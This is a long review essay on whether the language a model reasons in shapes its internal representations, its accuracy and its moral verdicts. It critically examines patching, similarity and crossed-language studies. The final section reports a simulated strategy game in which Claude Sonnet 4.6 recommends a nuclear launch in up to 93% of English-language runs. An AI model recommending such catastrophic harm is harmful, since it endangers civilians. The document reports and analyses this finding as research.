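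One of the five input languages was Chinese, which might have made the Chinese answer easier to find. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, avoided this problem by excluding both languages of the translation from the average. They also studied how shared concepts arise by testing 26 versions of the small model EuroLLM, saved at different points in its training. Even in early versions, the averaged states usually worked at least as well as ordinary translation, which suggests that the model did not first learn each language separately and connect them later.

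Patching helped more when the output was English than when it was Chinese, and least when it was Russian. This order matches the languages' shares of the training text. Körner and colleagues also examined the answers by hand and found that some of the apparent gain did not come from better translation. The French word *avocat* can mean "lawyer" or "avocado". The model sometimes chose "avocado" when translating normally, but "attorney" when patched with an average over other languages, which have separate words for the two meanings. The hidden state for a French word can therefore contain something specific to French, although a French sentence would normally make the intended meaning clear.

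These experiments used nouns that translate easily, such as "book" and "skirt". Dumas and colleagues mention *Waldeinsamkeit*, a German word for the feeling of being alone in the woods, as the kind of concept they did not test.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used a different method and found shared concepts in a larger model. Its researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They broke the model's internal activity down into "features", patterns that respond to particular ideas, and found that the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language. Even so, the shared features for "large" had a stronger direct connection to the English word than to the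 French and Chinese words. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trend across 20 models. The study defines a "neuron" as a single row or column in a model's tables of learned numbers, and looks for neurons whose removal substantially changes the output for text in a given language. Usually, fewer than 1% of neurons met this condition. In newer models, more of these neurons mattered for all six languages tested, and these shared neurons were also more important relative to the rest.

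The paper's title overstates this evidence. Chen and colleagues call the remaining neurons "exclusive" to a language, but their formula counts any neuron that isn't shared by all six languages, including one that matters for French and German but not for Thai. Removing the exclusive neurons also badly damaged the models' predictions, while removing the same number of random neurons made hardly any difference, so the models still depended on parts that not all languages share.

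### Grammar before words

The experiments with "book" and "lemon" did not test grammar, which is where Whorf expected language to have its influence. *Separating Syntax from Language* tests one grammatical difference, word order. French puts the noun before the adjective in *la voiture verte* ("the green car"), but Dutch puts the adjective first. The researchers asked Llama 3 to translate an English phrase about a green car into French, and copied in hidden states from a prompt that asked for "the red chair" in Dutch.

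| Layer from which the researchers copied the state | Next word | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | *voiture* (French, "car") | Nothing |
| From layer 14 | *verte* (French, "green") | Word order |
| From layer 17 | *groene* (Dutch, "green") | Word order and language |
| From layer 19 | *rode* (Dutch, "red") | Word order, language and concept |

Consistent with this, the logit lens showed the English word "apple" in the middle layers when the model translated the German for "red apple" into French, because French puts the noun first. When the model translated from French into German, the word was "red". The middle layers therefore decoded to English words but already followed the grammar of the output language. Word order on its own usually had only a small effect, though, and the effect was negligible in mGPT.

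This resembles Slobin's "thinking for speaking". To produce the next word, the model has to determine early whether it will be a noun or an adjective. The experiment gives no evidence that preparing to write French also changes the model's concept of an apple.

### Do shared concepts refute the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis?

David Noel Ng's blog post *Do LLMs Break the Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis?* (March 2026) used similar evidence to argue against the hypothesis. Ng wrote one sentence on each of eight topics, such as photosynthesis, soup and contract law, and used versions of each in eight languages. He compared the hidden states for all 64 sentences in four models. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3.5-27B.

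| Pairs of sentences | Number of pairs | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same content, different languages | 224 | 0.902 |
| Same language, different content | 224 | 0.891 |
| Different language and content | 1,568 | 0.829 |

In the middle layers of all four models, the representation of a Hindi sentence about photosynthesis was more similar to that of a Japanese sentence about photosynthesis than to that of a Hindi sentence about cooking. Ng calls this an "anti-Whorfian bottleneck" and concludes that the model removes language to think.

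The figures don't support such a strong conclusion. The difference between the first two rows is only 0.011, and the third row is a bigger problem. If the model had removed information about language, two Hindi sentences about different topics would be no more alike than a Hindi sentence and a French one about different topics. But sharing a language raised the similarity by 0.062, nearly as much as the 0.073 from sharing content. If these averages include the early and late layers, language may matter less in the middle layers, as Ng's layer-by-layer graphs suggest.

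Ng says the figures are centred, meaning that he first subtracted the average hidden state at each layer. But centring normally brings the average similarity over all pairs close to zero, so values this high look uncentred. A lack of centring would shrink the differences between the rows, but sharing a language would still matter almost as much as sharing content.

The larger problem is that the experiment doesn't test the weak hypothesis. A sentence like "photosynthesis converts light into chemical energy" means much the same in Hindi and Japanese, but the hypothesis concerns cases where languages differ, such as Russian's separate words for light and dark blue, or the Turkish verb forms that mark whether the speaker witnessed an event. Ng concedes most of this, writing that the effects of such features remain an open question, that the weak form "probably still holds", and that 64 sentences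 are only a proof of concept. His results are better evidence against the idea that a language confines a model to its own set of concepts, which is closer to the strong form.

### Language identity at every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, conclude that these features are represented throughout the model. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of each sentence, then averaged the results for all sentences in each language to find that language's centre. About 99% of sentences were nearest to the centre of their own language, in the middle layers as well as at the beginning and end.

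They also trained a simple classifier on the hidden states to distinguish about 200 languages. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. Differences in script probably explain part of this success. Thai, the only language in the set that uses the Thai script, scored almost 1, while Hindi, which shares its script with several others, scored about 0.75.

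But script can't be the only reason that representations differ between languages. Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that are identical in Spanish and Portuguese, such as *Este documento será publicado esta semana* ("This document will be published this week"). In the first layers, the model placed these sentences closer to Portuguese, but from layer 4 they began to move towards Spanish. Their hidden states also shifted when a clearly Spanish or Portuguese sentence came before them, with a larger shift after Portuguese. So the same words can have different hidden states depending on the language around them, although the preceding sentences sometimes differed in content too.

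These results seem to contradict the evidence for shared concepts, but a simple example shows that both can be true. Suppose that a hidden state has only four numbers. The first two represent the content and the last two represent the language:

| Sentence | Content part | Language part |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, about cooking | 3, 0 | 1, 0 |
| French, about cooking | 3, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Spanish, about law | 0, 3 | 1, 0 |
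| French, about law | 0, 3 | 0, 1 |

The two sentences about cooking have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while the two Spanish sentences have a similarity of only 0.1. By Ng's test, this model organises its hidden states almost entirely by content. But the same model also gets a perfect score on Martins and Dunn's test, because all four sentences are nearest to the centre of their own language. The Spanish centre is (1.5, 1.5, 1, 0) and the French centre is (1.5, 1.5, 0, 1). For example, the Spanish sentence about cooking has a similarity of 0.74 to the Spanish centre and 0.61 to the French one.

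The two tests disagree because averaging many sentences cancels out their content. Language then distinguishes one centre from another, so even a small language component is enough to tell them apart. The test with centres therefore can't show whether language or content matters more. Martins and Dunn do not rule out language-agnostic concepts in the middle layers, and they tested only one small model.

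The example also explains the patching results. Averaging the vectors for the two sentences about cooking gives (3, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which keeps the content intact and only mixes the languages, as Dumas and colleagues expected if concepts are shared. Schut and colleagues similarly describe the hidden state for "the capital of Canada" as the sum of an Ottawa part and an English part.

### Keeping information without using it

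Keeping track of the language helps a model answer in the right one, but a later layer can compute other things without using that information. Suppose a layer determines whether a text is about food by subtracting the second number in the hidden state from the first. It gets 3 for cooking and −3 for law, in either language. Someone inspecting the hidden state could still identify the language, but the language would not affect the result.

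Suppose that the layer also adds half of the third number. It would get 3.5 for cooking in Spanish and 3 in French, so the language would slightly affect the model's judgement. This would be the kind of temporary effect that the weak hypothesis predicts. Both models have the same hidden states up to this layer, so researchers couldn't tell them apart using similarities or classifiers. They would need to change only the language part and see whether the judgement changes.

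Schut and colleagues came close to this when they gradually mixed the hidden states for the same question about a capital city in two languages. The language of the answer changed as the mix changed, but accuracy did not change significantly. This would be expected if the language part only determines how the model expresses the answer. But the capital of Canada is the same in every language, so language had little opportunity to influence the content of the answer.

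A better test would use a distinction that one language requires and the other doesn't. A researcher could give a model Russian and English descriptions of objects in various blues, and later ask it which objects were most alike. The English text would have to say "light blue" and "dark blue", or the Russian text would contain more information. If the model separated the two blues more sharply in Russian, patching could show whether the language part caused the difference.

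Even if a model's middle layers represented only meaning, the language it reasons in could affect its answer through the wording of its reasoning trace.

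## Does a model reason less accurately in some languages?

Maths problems have the same answer in every language, so they offer a simple way to test whether the language a model reasons in matters. But a model could do worse in Swahili than in English for two reasons. It may have less *skill* in Swahili and so misread the question or lose track of its own steps, just as a French student might fail a chemistry exam in Japanese because her Japanese is poor. Or Swahili may have an *influence* on its reasoning, with some feature of the language leading even a fluent model to different conclusions. Only influence would support the weak hypothesis.

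If a language influences a model's reasoning, it should also produce a more specific pattern of errors. German number words put the units before the tens, so 21 is *einundzwanzig*, "one-and-twenty". If a model equally good at German and French confused 21 with 12 more often when reasoning in German, the German number words would be a plausible cause. Poor German would more likely cause mistakes of every kind.

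### How to change the reasoning language

The simplest method of language forcing is to tell a model which language to think in, but models often don't follow the instruction. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) told a model to think in French, but it nearly always thought in English. When they asked for Japanese, it usually thought in Chinese.

A more reliable method is to write the first words of the trace in the desired language and let the model continue. A trace that begins in Spanish, for example, tends to stay in Spanish. Qi and colleagues used a translated statement that the model would now think in the user's language. In *Language Matters*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) used typical opening words, such as "Okay" for English and *Primero* ("first") for Spanish.

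*Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong et al., 2025) compared these methods on s1, a model trained on 1,000 English examples to write long traces. For four languages with relatively little training text (Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai), the model wrote only 6% of the trace in the requested language when given an instruction. This rose to 91% when it was given an opening phrase and a translated "Wait" that made it continue when it tried to stop.

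Other methods change the model itself. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example traces in the chosen language. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own traces, and training makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward can depend on the trace's language as well as the answer.

### From a small cost to a large one

In *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners*, Shi, Suzgun and colleagues (2022) had professional translators put 250 school maths problems into ten languages, creating a test called MGSM that is still widely used. Google's PaLM solved 48% of the problems when the examples in its prompt showed reasoning in the language of the question, and 51% when they showed reasoning in English. Writing out the steps mattered far more than their language, since PaLM solved only 19% without them. Swahili made up just 0.005% of PaLM's training text and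 English 78%, yet the four least represented of the ten languages averaged only three percentage points below the other six.

In 2025, researchers found larger losses of accuracy in models that had learned to write long reasoning traces mainly from English or Chinese examples. Qi and colleagues tested one such model on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Adding an opening phrase raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98%, but accuracy fell from 26% to 17%. On the easier MGSM problems, the same model's accuracy rose slightly, from 70% to 72%.

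Tam and colleagues used 500 problems of intermediate difficulty. The table shows results for two of the four models they tested: a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and QwQ, with 32 billion.

| Language of the question | Llama, reasoning in English | Llama, reasoning in that language | QwQ, reasoning in English | QwQ, reasoning in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
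| Chinese | 78.8% | 73.6% | 92.4% | 90.6% |
| Spanish | 80.2% | 46.8% | 92.2% | 93.2% |
| Russian | 78.4% | 59.4% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
| Japanese | 74.6% | 32.6% | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| Korean | 69.8% | 41.6% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| Telugu | 42.2% | 16.8% | 84.4% | 65.2% |
| Swahili | 37.0% | 3.8% | 67.8% | 55.6% |

Reasoning in Spanish lowered the Llama model's accuracy by 33 points but didn't lower QwQ's. Both models used the same language, so Spanish grammar and vocabulary can't explain the Llama model's loss. QwQ still loses accuracy in some other languages, most of all in Telugu and Swahili, which have the least training text of the seven languages.

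### Reading the question and reasoning about it

Even when QwQ reasoned in English, it solved only 68% of the Swahili problems. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) divides the task into understanding the question, reasoning, and writing the answer, any of which can fail. A mismatched condition helps to separate the first two. Yong and colleagues combined every question language with every reasoning language in a version of s1 with 14 billion parameters. These are their MGSM results for English and Swahili:

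| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Question in English | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| Question in Swahili | 59.6% | 44.4% |

Accuracy fell by 10 points when the question was in English but the model reasoned in Swahili, and by 35 points when the question was in Swahili but the model reasoned in English. So the model's lower accuracy in Swahili comes mostly from difficulty understanding the question, not from difficulty reasoning in the language.

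The choice of reasoning language hardly mattered among the languages that s1 knows well. Averaged over all eleven question languages, it got 84.4% right when reasoning in English, 83.7% in French and 82.2% in Chinese. It did best on English questions when it reasoned in Chinese (96.8%), but that is only six more correct answers out of 250 than when it reasoned in English. With eleven languages to compare, one is likely to beat English by luck.

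Models sometimes abandon a language they handle badly, and they can solve more problems when they do. In *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, Shafique and Marchisio (2026) told a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to reason in Swahili. On the easiest problems, it wrote 90% of its reasoning traces in Swahili and solved 4.5% of them. On the next level of difficulty, it wrote only 2% of its traces in Swahili and solved 36% of the problems.

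### Can training remove the cost?

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 100 or 250 examples each in Japanese, Thai and Telugu. It then used these languages more reliably but still lost accuracy. Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, used far more data, about 2.5 million traces per language, which another model had translated from English into German, Italian, Spanish and French. They took two small models that reasoned only in English and fine-tuned each one separately for each language, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and staying in the language. The scores below are averages over six tests, three in maths and science and three in reading and general knowledge.

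| Model | Language | Before, reasoning in English | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | German | 63.5 | 55.8 | 63.7 |
| | Italian | 64.9 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
| | Spanish | 66.0 | 62.5 | 63.0 |
| | French | 64.5 | 60.9 | 61.8 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | German | 59.9 | 42.6 | 60.7 |
| | Italian | 63.3 | 44.2 | 64.7 |
| | Spanish | 69.9 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| | French | 67.9 | 45.4 | 58.7 |

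Fine-tuning lowered maths and science scores the most, by 4 to 11 points in SmolLM3 and by 25 to 34 in OpenThinker3. Reinforcement learning then brought the overall averages for German and Italian back to the original level or above. OpenThinker3's maths and science scores stayed about three points below the original level in both languages, but its other scores rose. Gurgurov and colleagues write that Spanish and French regained most of what they had lost in fine-tuning, but by their own averages, only French in OpenThinker3 did.

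The comparison also favours the new languages somewhat, because the original models did not get the extra training. Fine-tuning SmolLM3 on the English traces raised its English average from 74.3 to 77.0. A German-reasoning model that matches the original might therefore still trail an English-reasoning model given the same extra training.

Even so, if a model does as well in German or Italian after training as it did in English before, it was held back by too little practice at reasoning in that language, not by the language itself. A gap that remains after training doesn't show that the language is at fault, because the training may not have been good enough. Spanish and Italian are close relatives, so it would be surprising if Spanish grammar blocked reasoning that Italian grammar allowed. Gurgurov and colleagues used the same training settings for every language and suggest that Spanish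 and French may need their own.

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (Jinnai, 2026) shows that earlier training on Japanese text greatly affects how readily a model learns to reason in Japanese. Jinnai rewarded two versions of the same model for reasoning in Japanese. The version with extra Japanese training text learned to within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, while the ordinary version still wrote almost entirely in English after 15,000 steps. The successful model reasoned in Japanese every time, even on English questions. Its reasoning was about as accurate as English reasoning on most English tests but less accurate on Japanese ones. Most of the problems it had trained on were in English.

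Also, 85% of its traces opened with a question about whether it was allowed to solve the problem. Jinnai attributes this to the reinforcement learning, though a reader might take it for Japanese politeness. So differences in how traces read can come from a quirk of one model's training.

*Building Multilingual Bridges* (Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far. Its small model, with 3.35 billion parameters, kept to the user's language more than 93% of the time across 60 languages with little loss of accuracy, even though some of those languages had no reasoning examples in its training. Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that reasoning is largely language-agnostic. The skill seems to transfer between languages, but most of the non-English traces in this study and in ReasonXL were translated from English. A model that learns from translated English reasoning has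 little chance to pick up habits particular to Zulu or Italian, so its success is weak evidence that no such habits exist.

### Reasoning in the language of the documents

The reasoning language may matter more when a model works through long documents. In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) gave a model a search tool and three German books about the fictional world of a role-playing game. Without the books, the model knew almost nothing about this world. The 585 questions and their answers were in German, and only the reasoning language changed. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

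The model scored 3.70 when forced to reason in German and 3.49 when forced to reason in French, a statistically significant difference, although it does better in French than in German on general tests. Hauck and colleagues conclude that German helped because it matched the documents' language, not because the model was more skilled in it. But German had no clear advantage over English, which scored 3.72 when the model was free to choose its reasoning language and 3.67 when forced. The model scored highest, 3.90, when it wrote no reasoning trace, though part of this lead may come from the grader's preference for short answers.

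French may also have done worse because the model, when reasoning in French, sometimes typed its searches in French, which is a poor way to find a passage in a German book. If German helped only because it matched the books, French might have done better than German had the books been in French.

### Using several languages in training

Some researchers treat the reasoning language as something to optimise. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization*, propose a form of reinforcement learning called polyGRPO. For each training problem, the model writes five answers, four in randomly chosen languages and one in whatever language it likes. Each answer earns one point for being correct and one for following the required format. The method then compares each answer with the other four:

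advantage = (reward − average reward of the five) / standard deviation of the five

If all five answers follow the format and two are correct, the rewards are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. The correct answers have an advantage of about 1.2 and the others about −0.8, so training makes the correct ones more likely, whatever their language.

The researchers also trained a model on the same problems with answers only in English. On four tests in English, the original model averaged 63.9%, the English-only version 66.8% and the polyGRPO version 70.6%, so training in several languages helped even on English questions.

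This need not mean that any language contributes its own way of reasoning. Reinforcement learning needs a mixture of good and bad attempts, because if all five answers earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. Changing the language is one way to vary the attempts. Asking for five different methods in English might work as well, and comparing the two approaches would show whether the languages themselves matter.

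### Cultural questions

The best case for reasoning in another language comes from questions about particular cultures. In *x1*, Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose a reasoning language for each question. Each model first learned to reason in 30 languages by translating its own reasoning traces. It then answered training questions once in English and once in another language, and learned from whichever answer was better. The training included no new texts about the cultures.

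On CulturalBench, a set of English questions about 45 countries and regions, this raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 78.2% to 81.6%. Ye and colleagues also counted the claims about culture in the traces and used another model to check them. The trained model's traces contained fewer claims on average (2.8 instead of 3.4), but a larger share were correct (55% instead of 49%). In the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the correct share rose from 46% to 57%.

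Ye and colleagues argue that this advantage persists as models grow, unlike the advantage in school maths. The net benefit on questions where the model changed its reasoning language stayed about the same in larger models, but the largest model's overall accuracy on CulturalBench rose by only 0.7 points. The recall figures also compare a trained model with an untrained one, and learning from the better of two answers could improve recall in any language.

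Yong and colleagues, however, found only small and inconsistent gains when they forced s1 to reason in the language of a culture-specific question. Tam and colleagues found gains for only a few regions, such as a one-point gain for southern Europe. Jinnai's model did worse than its predecessor on two Japanese tests of moral and social judgement. It also did worse on a translated test based on English speakers' views, which suggests that training heavily on maths and code reduced its performance more generally.

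When reasoning in the local language helps, it may be because the model learned the relevant facts in that language. If it read about a Korean holiday custom mostly in Korean, Korean words in the trace should make the custom easier to recall. The Russian-English bilinguals may be a human parallel, since they were more accurate at new sums in the language they had learned them in. In such cases, the reasoning language affects the answer because the facts are linked to it, not because of its grammar or vocabulary. If people had written about the custom mostly in English, reasoning in English should help instead.

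Kang and Kim (2025), in *LLMs Are Globally Multilingual Yet Locally Monolingual*, tested something close to this with factual questions from Chinese, Korean and Arabic exams. They translated the questions into English and told four models to think in the original language but answer in English. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 3.2 points in all twelve combinations of model and language. However, the models usually wrote their whole response in English, so "think in Korean" may have worked as a hint that the question was about Korea. The largest gain came from Google's Gemini on the Chinese questions, the one case where most of the responses were not in English.

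Kang and Kim also trained a Llama model on 100,000 statements about Korean culture and tested it on English versions of the Korean questions. Training on the statements in Korean barely changed its accuracy, from 62.8% to 62.9%, while training on them in English raised it to 64.6%. This fits the idea that models recall facts best in the language they learned them in, although the statements did not directly cover the test questions.

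Researchers could run a cleaner test by inventing customs for a fictional country and training a model on half of them in Korean and the other half in English. If reasoning in Korean helped only with the customs the model learned in Korean, the language in which it learned them would explain the benefit. If it helped equally with both halves, Korean itself would be a more likely cause, provided the model was no more skilled in Korean than in English.

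## Does a model reach different judgements when it reasons in another language?

Unlike maths problems, moral dilemmas often have no single right answer. Two sensible people can read the same story and disagree about who was in the wrong, and a model fluent in two languages might likewise reach a different verdict in each. Such a difference would be better evidence that language influences the model's reasoning than a wrong answer to a maths problem would be.

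### Why translating the prompt is not enough

Studies usually translate a question and compare the answers. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) is an early example. In March 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, asked four OpenAI and Anthropic models to score topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society. With Arabic prompts, homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion generally scored lower and religion scored higher. Political answers also vary, but not in a consistent direction. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the gap between Portuguese and Chinese, the two languages that differed most, narrows or reverses depending on the topic.

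These comparisons show that something about the prompt affects the model's judgements, but they don't identify what. Translating a prompt into Arabic changes the input language and usually the language of the answer. It may also change the language the model reasons in, and it may slightly change the prompt's meaning.

Lack of skill in a language could also cause these differences, even on moral questions. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *One Model, Many Morals* that 13 models' moral judgements differed substantially between languages. The models generally matched people's judgements best in English, even when those came from Chinese sources. If using Chinese simply brought out Chinese moral views, the models should have matched the Chinese judgements better in Chinese.

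The input language can also affect a model that writes no reasoning. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) gave a survey of cultural values to JEV, a model that returns only a probability for each answer. They asked it to answer as various Saudis and Americans. Its answers for the two groups differed less in Arabic than in English, and this depended mainly on the language of the questions, not that of the descriptions of the people. Since JEV generates no text, the language of its written reasoning can't be the cause.

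### Crossing the two languages

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separate the two effects with mismatched conditions. They give a model a dilemma in English and tell it to reason in Chinese, or the reverse, and compare the results with the two matched conditions. They then calculate two averages:

input effect = (1/*n*) Σₜ |Y(B, *t*) − Y(A, *t*)|

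reasoning effect = (1/*n*) Σₛ |Y(*s*, B) − Y(*s*, A)|

Y(*s*, *t*) is the percentage of cases in which the model gives a certain verdict when the input language is *s* and the reasoning language is *t*. A and B are the languages being compared, and *n* is the number of languages in the experiment, here two. The first formula changes only the input language, and the second changes only the reasoning language.

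The vertical bars remove any minus signs, so the formulas measure how far the verdicts move but not in which direction. This can be misleading. If a model blames somebody in 30% of cases when the two languages match and in 50% when they differ, both effects come out at 20 points, even though it is the mismatch that makes the model harsher and not either language by itself.

### Who was in the wrong?

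In one of Li and colleagues' dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese.

Li and colleagues used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 that the researchers adapted from a Chinese collection. The models had to judge whether the narrator had acted wrongly. The study tested 13 models, nine of them in all four conditions. Of the other four, two would not reason in Chinese and two do not write reasoning traces.

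On average, the 13 models blamed the storyteller in 40% of the Reddit dilemmas, while Reddit users had done so in 54%. Reasoning in Chinese tended to make the models even more lenient, whereas changing the language of the dilemma made some harsher and others more lenient.

The table shows the effects in the nine models. The first two rows use the formulas, and the last two count the individual verdicts that changed.

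| Measure | Dilemmas | Changing the input language | Changing the reasoning language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift in the blame rate | Reddit | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |
| | Chinese | 3.3 points | 6.9 points |
| Verdicts that changed | Reddit | 18% | 18% |
| | Chinese | 16% | 13% |

By the first measure, the reasoning language matters about twice as much as the input language. By the second, it matters no more than the input language, and slightly less for the Chinese dilemmas. The results differ because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the first measure. If a model newly blames ten people and newly excuses ten others, its blame rate stays the same. The changes in verdicts mostly cancelled out when the input language changed, but less so when the reasoning language changed.

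The size of that effect is uncertain, because applying the formulas to the blame rates Li and colleagues list for each model does not reproduce their averages. The recalculated effects are 11.3 points for reasoning language and 7.2 for input language on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. Reasoning language still has the larger effect, but the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3. Three of the nine models also show the misleading pattern described above. For example, Grok 4 blamed the storyteller in 34% and 29% of the Reddit dilemmas when the input and reasoning languages matched, and in 54% and 48% when they did not.

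The translations probably don't explain these shifts. Language models had produced the original translations, so Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit experiment on eight models with Chinese text from Google Translate. The average shifts were similar, at 7.8 points for reasoning language and 3.4 for input language. But one model, Baidu's Ernie, shifted by 28 points with reasoning language. Without Ernie, the averages would be 4.9 and 2.9.

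### What else the instruction changed

Li and colleagues changed the reasoning language with an instruction that began "You are a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese" and also required the answer to be in Chinese. The instruction therefore changed the model's persona and output language as well as its reasoning language, and any of the three could have affected the verdict.

The persona may have mattered. In one dilemma, the moderator of a discussion site deletes every controversial thread. A model called this censorship when everything was in English, but when everything was in Chinese, it excused the moderator and remarked that in China, managing social media means keeping the internet clean. Nothing in the story placed the site in China, so the model apparently inferred the setting from the language.

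To test for this, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but apply exactly the moral standards they would use in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones then fell from 50% to 37% for Ernie, from 29% to 25% for Qwen and from 12% to 8% for Claude. But the test used only 30 stories, so these reductions amount to between one and four verdicts per model.

The models nearly always reasoned in Chinese about English dilemmas when told to, but several often failed to reason in English about Chinese ones. In the six models that followed the instruction more than 90% of the time, changing the reasoning language shifted judgements by an average of 5.2 points and changing the input language by 3.5, a smaller difference than in the full group.

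Ernie never complied when told to reason in English about the Chinese versions of the Chinese dilemmas. But it blamed the storyteller in 44% of them when given that instruction, compared with 32% when told to reason in Chinese. If it was reasoning in Chinese both times, the language of the trace can't explain the difference, which must come from something else in the instruction.

The Chinese traces were also about a quarter as long as the English ones, counted in characters. Much of this difference is due to the script, since Chinese needs far fewer characters than English to say the same thing. But lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter explanations, so if the models did deliberate less in Chinese, that could explain part of their leniency.

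Finally, Li and colleagues examined whether the verdicts changed because the reasoning did. They compared 13,017 pairs of traces in which the same model considered the same dilemma in the same input language, once with each reasoning instruction. The verdicts differed in 19% of all pairs. Among the quarter of pairs with the most similar traces, they still differed in 14%. This suggests that the reasoning language affects both which traces a model writes, p(r|q) in the earlier formula, and which answer follows from a given trace, p(a|q,r).

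That conclusion depends on a rough measure of similarity, which compares the overall meaning of two texts. Two traces that mention the same facts but weigh them differently could count as similar while supporting opposite verdicts. Li and colleagues also ran each condition only once and did not check how many verdicts would change if they just reworded the instruction in English, so some of the 14% may be unrelated to the use of Chinese.

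Where the verdicts did shift, the models seem to have changed how readily they blamed people more than which moral considerations influenced their verdicts. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly considerations such as harm, loyalty and authority predicted each model's verdicts. The ranking of these considerations stayed much the same across languages, but overall severity changed. Farid and colleagues found that models applied much the same moral ideas in every language, although their judgements differed.

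### A nuclear launch in Japanese

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) reports a much larger effect in a simulated strategy game. The model advises a fictional country, Alpha, which is competing with Beta, another country, for a resource. In each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, so the model makes only one decision, in the last round. Launching guarantees victory without risk of retaliation, and the prompt doesn't mention civilians or ethics.

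There were three versions of the game, with Alpha losing, level or winning. Touchent ran each version 30 times per language on nine models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched much less often in Japanese, except when Alpha was losing and had no other way to win:

| Alpha's position | Launches in English | Launches in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% |

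These are matched conditions, so they can't show which language was responsible. Touchent therefore ran a crossed test on Sonnet with the version in which Alpha is winning. Each prompt now included an instruction to think, reason and write all analysis in English or in Japanese. The launch rates were:

| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
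| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Li and colleagues' formulas give:

reasoning effect = (|37 − 93| + |7 − 80|) / 2 = (56 + 73) / 2 = 64.5 points

input effect = (|80 − 93| + |7 − 37|) / 2 = (13 + 30) / 2 = 21.5 points

Both changes to Japanese reduced launches, so it doesn't matter here that the formulas don't distinguish increases from decreases. The top row gives the most informative comparison because both of its conditions use the same English prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 translated the prompts, and a subtle difference in its Japanese wording could have encouraged restraint, but that can't explain the top row's drop from 93% to 37%.

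Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap between 93% and 37%, although each cell contains only 30 runs. The 37% is 11 launches, and the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 54%, which is still far below 93%. The effect of the input language is less certain, because the drop from 37% to 7% is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.01) but the drop from 93% to 80% is not.

The instruction about which language to reason in raises a more serious difficulty. Given an English prompt without it, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs. Telling it to reason in English, which it was presumably doing already, raised this to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese left the rate almost unchanged at 37%. The English instruction may therefore have made the model more aggressive, which would account for most of the 56-point gap between English and Japanese reasoning. Touchent suggests that deliberate analysis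 in English strengthens the model's focus on strategy, but the instruction's insistent wording could have had the same effect.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning that Touchent examined came before the decision. The prompt's fixed format put the chosen level of pressure before the reasoning, so a model that followed this order had already chosen when it wrote its reasons. The model may have reasoned in a hidden trace first, but Touchent could not see such a trace or check its language.

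When Alpha was winning, 80% of Sonnet's Japanese explanations contained terms such as "moral cost" or "civilians", compared with 43% of its English ones. In English, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs with such terms and in 11 of the 17 without them. Sonnet may have decided against launching for moral reasons, but a model that had just decided against a launch would also be likely to mention civilians when explaining why.

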